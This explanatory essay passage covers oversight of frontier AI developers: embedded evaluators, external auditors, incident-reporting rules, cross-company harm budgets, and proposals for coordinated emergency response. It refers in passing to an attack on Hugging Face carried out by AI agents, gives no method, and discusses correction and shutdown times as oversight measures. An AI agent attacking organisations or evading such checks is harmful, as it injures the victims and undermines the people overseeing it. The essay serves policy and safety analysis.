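Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes an arrangement in which six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. The company compares them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

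OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delays can matter a great deal when successive models appear weeks apart. A company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days for evaluators who test a released model under the European Code.

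These arrangements are a clear improvement on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which three people made short visits and had to ask for the data they wanted. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators are there because the companies invited them. A company could decline to renew an arrangement after a critical report, and an evaluator that wants to return may soften its criticism.

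Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on the grounds that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. The three dispute OpenAI's account, and OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitant to answer evaluators' questions.

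Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed, under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before anyone knows what standards the auditors should apply. How useful the audits are will depend on whether those standards include something measurable, such as the time from an alert to a complete shutdown.

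Different people could check different parts of the calculation:

| Input | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Sessions a day, *N* | An auditor with access to usage records |
| Estimated rate of harm, *h* | An embedded evaluator who can repeat the tests, though not for rare harms |
| Correction time, *T* | An auditor or evaluator who watches an unannounced drill |
| Further harm after withdrawal, *r* | Victims, and agencies that collect incident reports |
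| Bearable harm, *B* | Nobody can verify a choice, but a regulator could make it |

Incident-reporting laws can reveal some of what people inside the company can't see. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. But a loss of control over a model counts mainly if it kills or injures somebody, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify. The law also requires these developers to publish their safety policies, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own policy. This gives them a reason to make vague commitments, such as acting "as appropriate", that are hard to violate.

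The European Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's five days would have started around 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. Such a rule can shorten the delay between noticing a harm and reporting it, which may have been part of the problem in the Medicare case, but it can't make a developer notice the harm sooner.

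People outside the company may notice harm first, and the EU now gives them ways to report it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a complaints tool open to any person or company, a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These could be especially useful for harms that no single customer can see in full, if the AI Office has enough people to read the complaints.

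### Harm that spans several companies

All of these checks concern one company at a time. Suppose three developers each make a release like the invented one, and each budgets for 20 break-ins. Their budgets add up to 60, but people may be able to bear only 20 in total. If the estimates are right, the three releases should cause six break-ins in four days, so the largest tolerable *k* is about 3.3 for all three together, compared with 10 for one alone. No developer would discover this from its own figures or be able to fix it alone.

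The same gap exists in planning for emergencies. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect responses that need several organizations. A company can plan how to withdraw its own model, but an attack may also involve a cloud provider, other developers, a hospital and a government agency. They might not discuss what to do until the attack is under way.

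Mengesha's explanation is that companies have little reason to pay for this kind of preparation. Suppose a shared emergency system would cost $10 million and save each of five companies $4 million. It would be worth $20 million to them together, but no company would build it alone, and each would prefer that the others paid. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments Mengesha cites, players had to contribute money to avoid a disaster, and cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much would be enough. A published limit on the total harm people could bear might help by reducing that uncertainty, although the figure would itself be uncertain.

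Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans for the same set of emergencies, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post a bond or buy insurance that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met.

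The bond addresses the risk that a company will file an impressive plan and then ignore it. But somebody would have to prove that the conditions had been met, and a company with money at stake might write conditions that are hard to meet or prove. A detailed plan for stopping an attack would also be useful to an attacker. Mengesha suggests restricting who can read the plans, though that would make it harder for the public to judge them.

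American nuclear power has a stronger financial version of this idea. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other large reactors must contribute to a shared fund, so each company has a reason to care how safely the others work. But the law also caps the industry's total liability, so victims or taxpayers could still bear the largest losses.

AI companies could start with something much simpler. In July, the safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of an attack, and the company didn't learn for days whose agents had attacked it. A useful plan for such an emergency might fit on one page. It would include a phone number at each AI company that someone answers at night, and a way for the victim of an attack to get past the safeguards within an hour.
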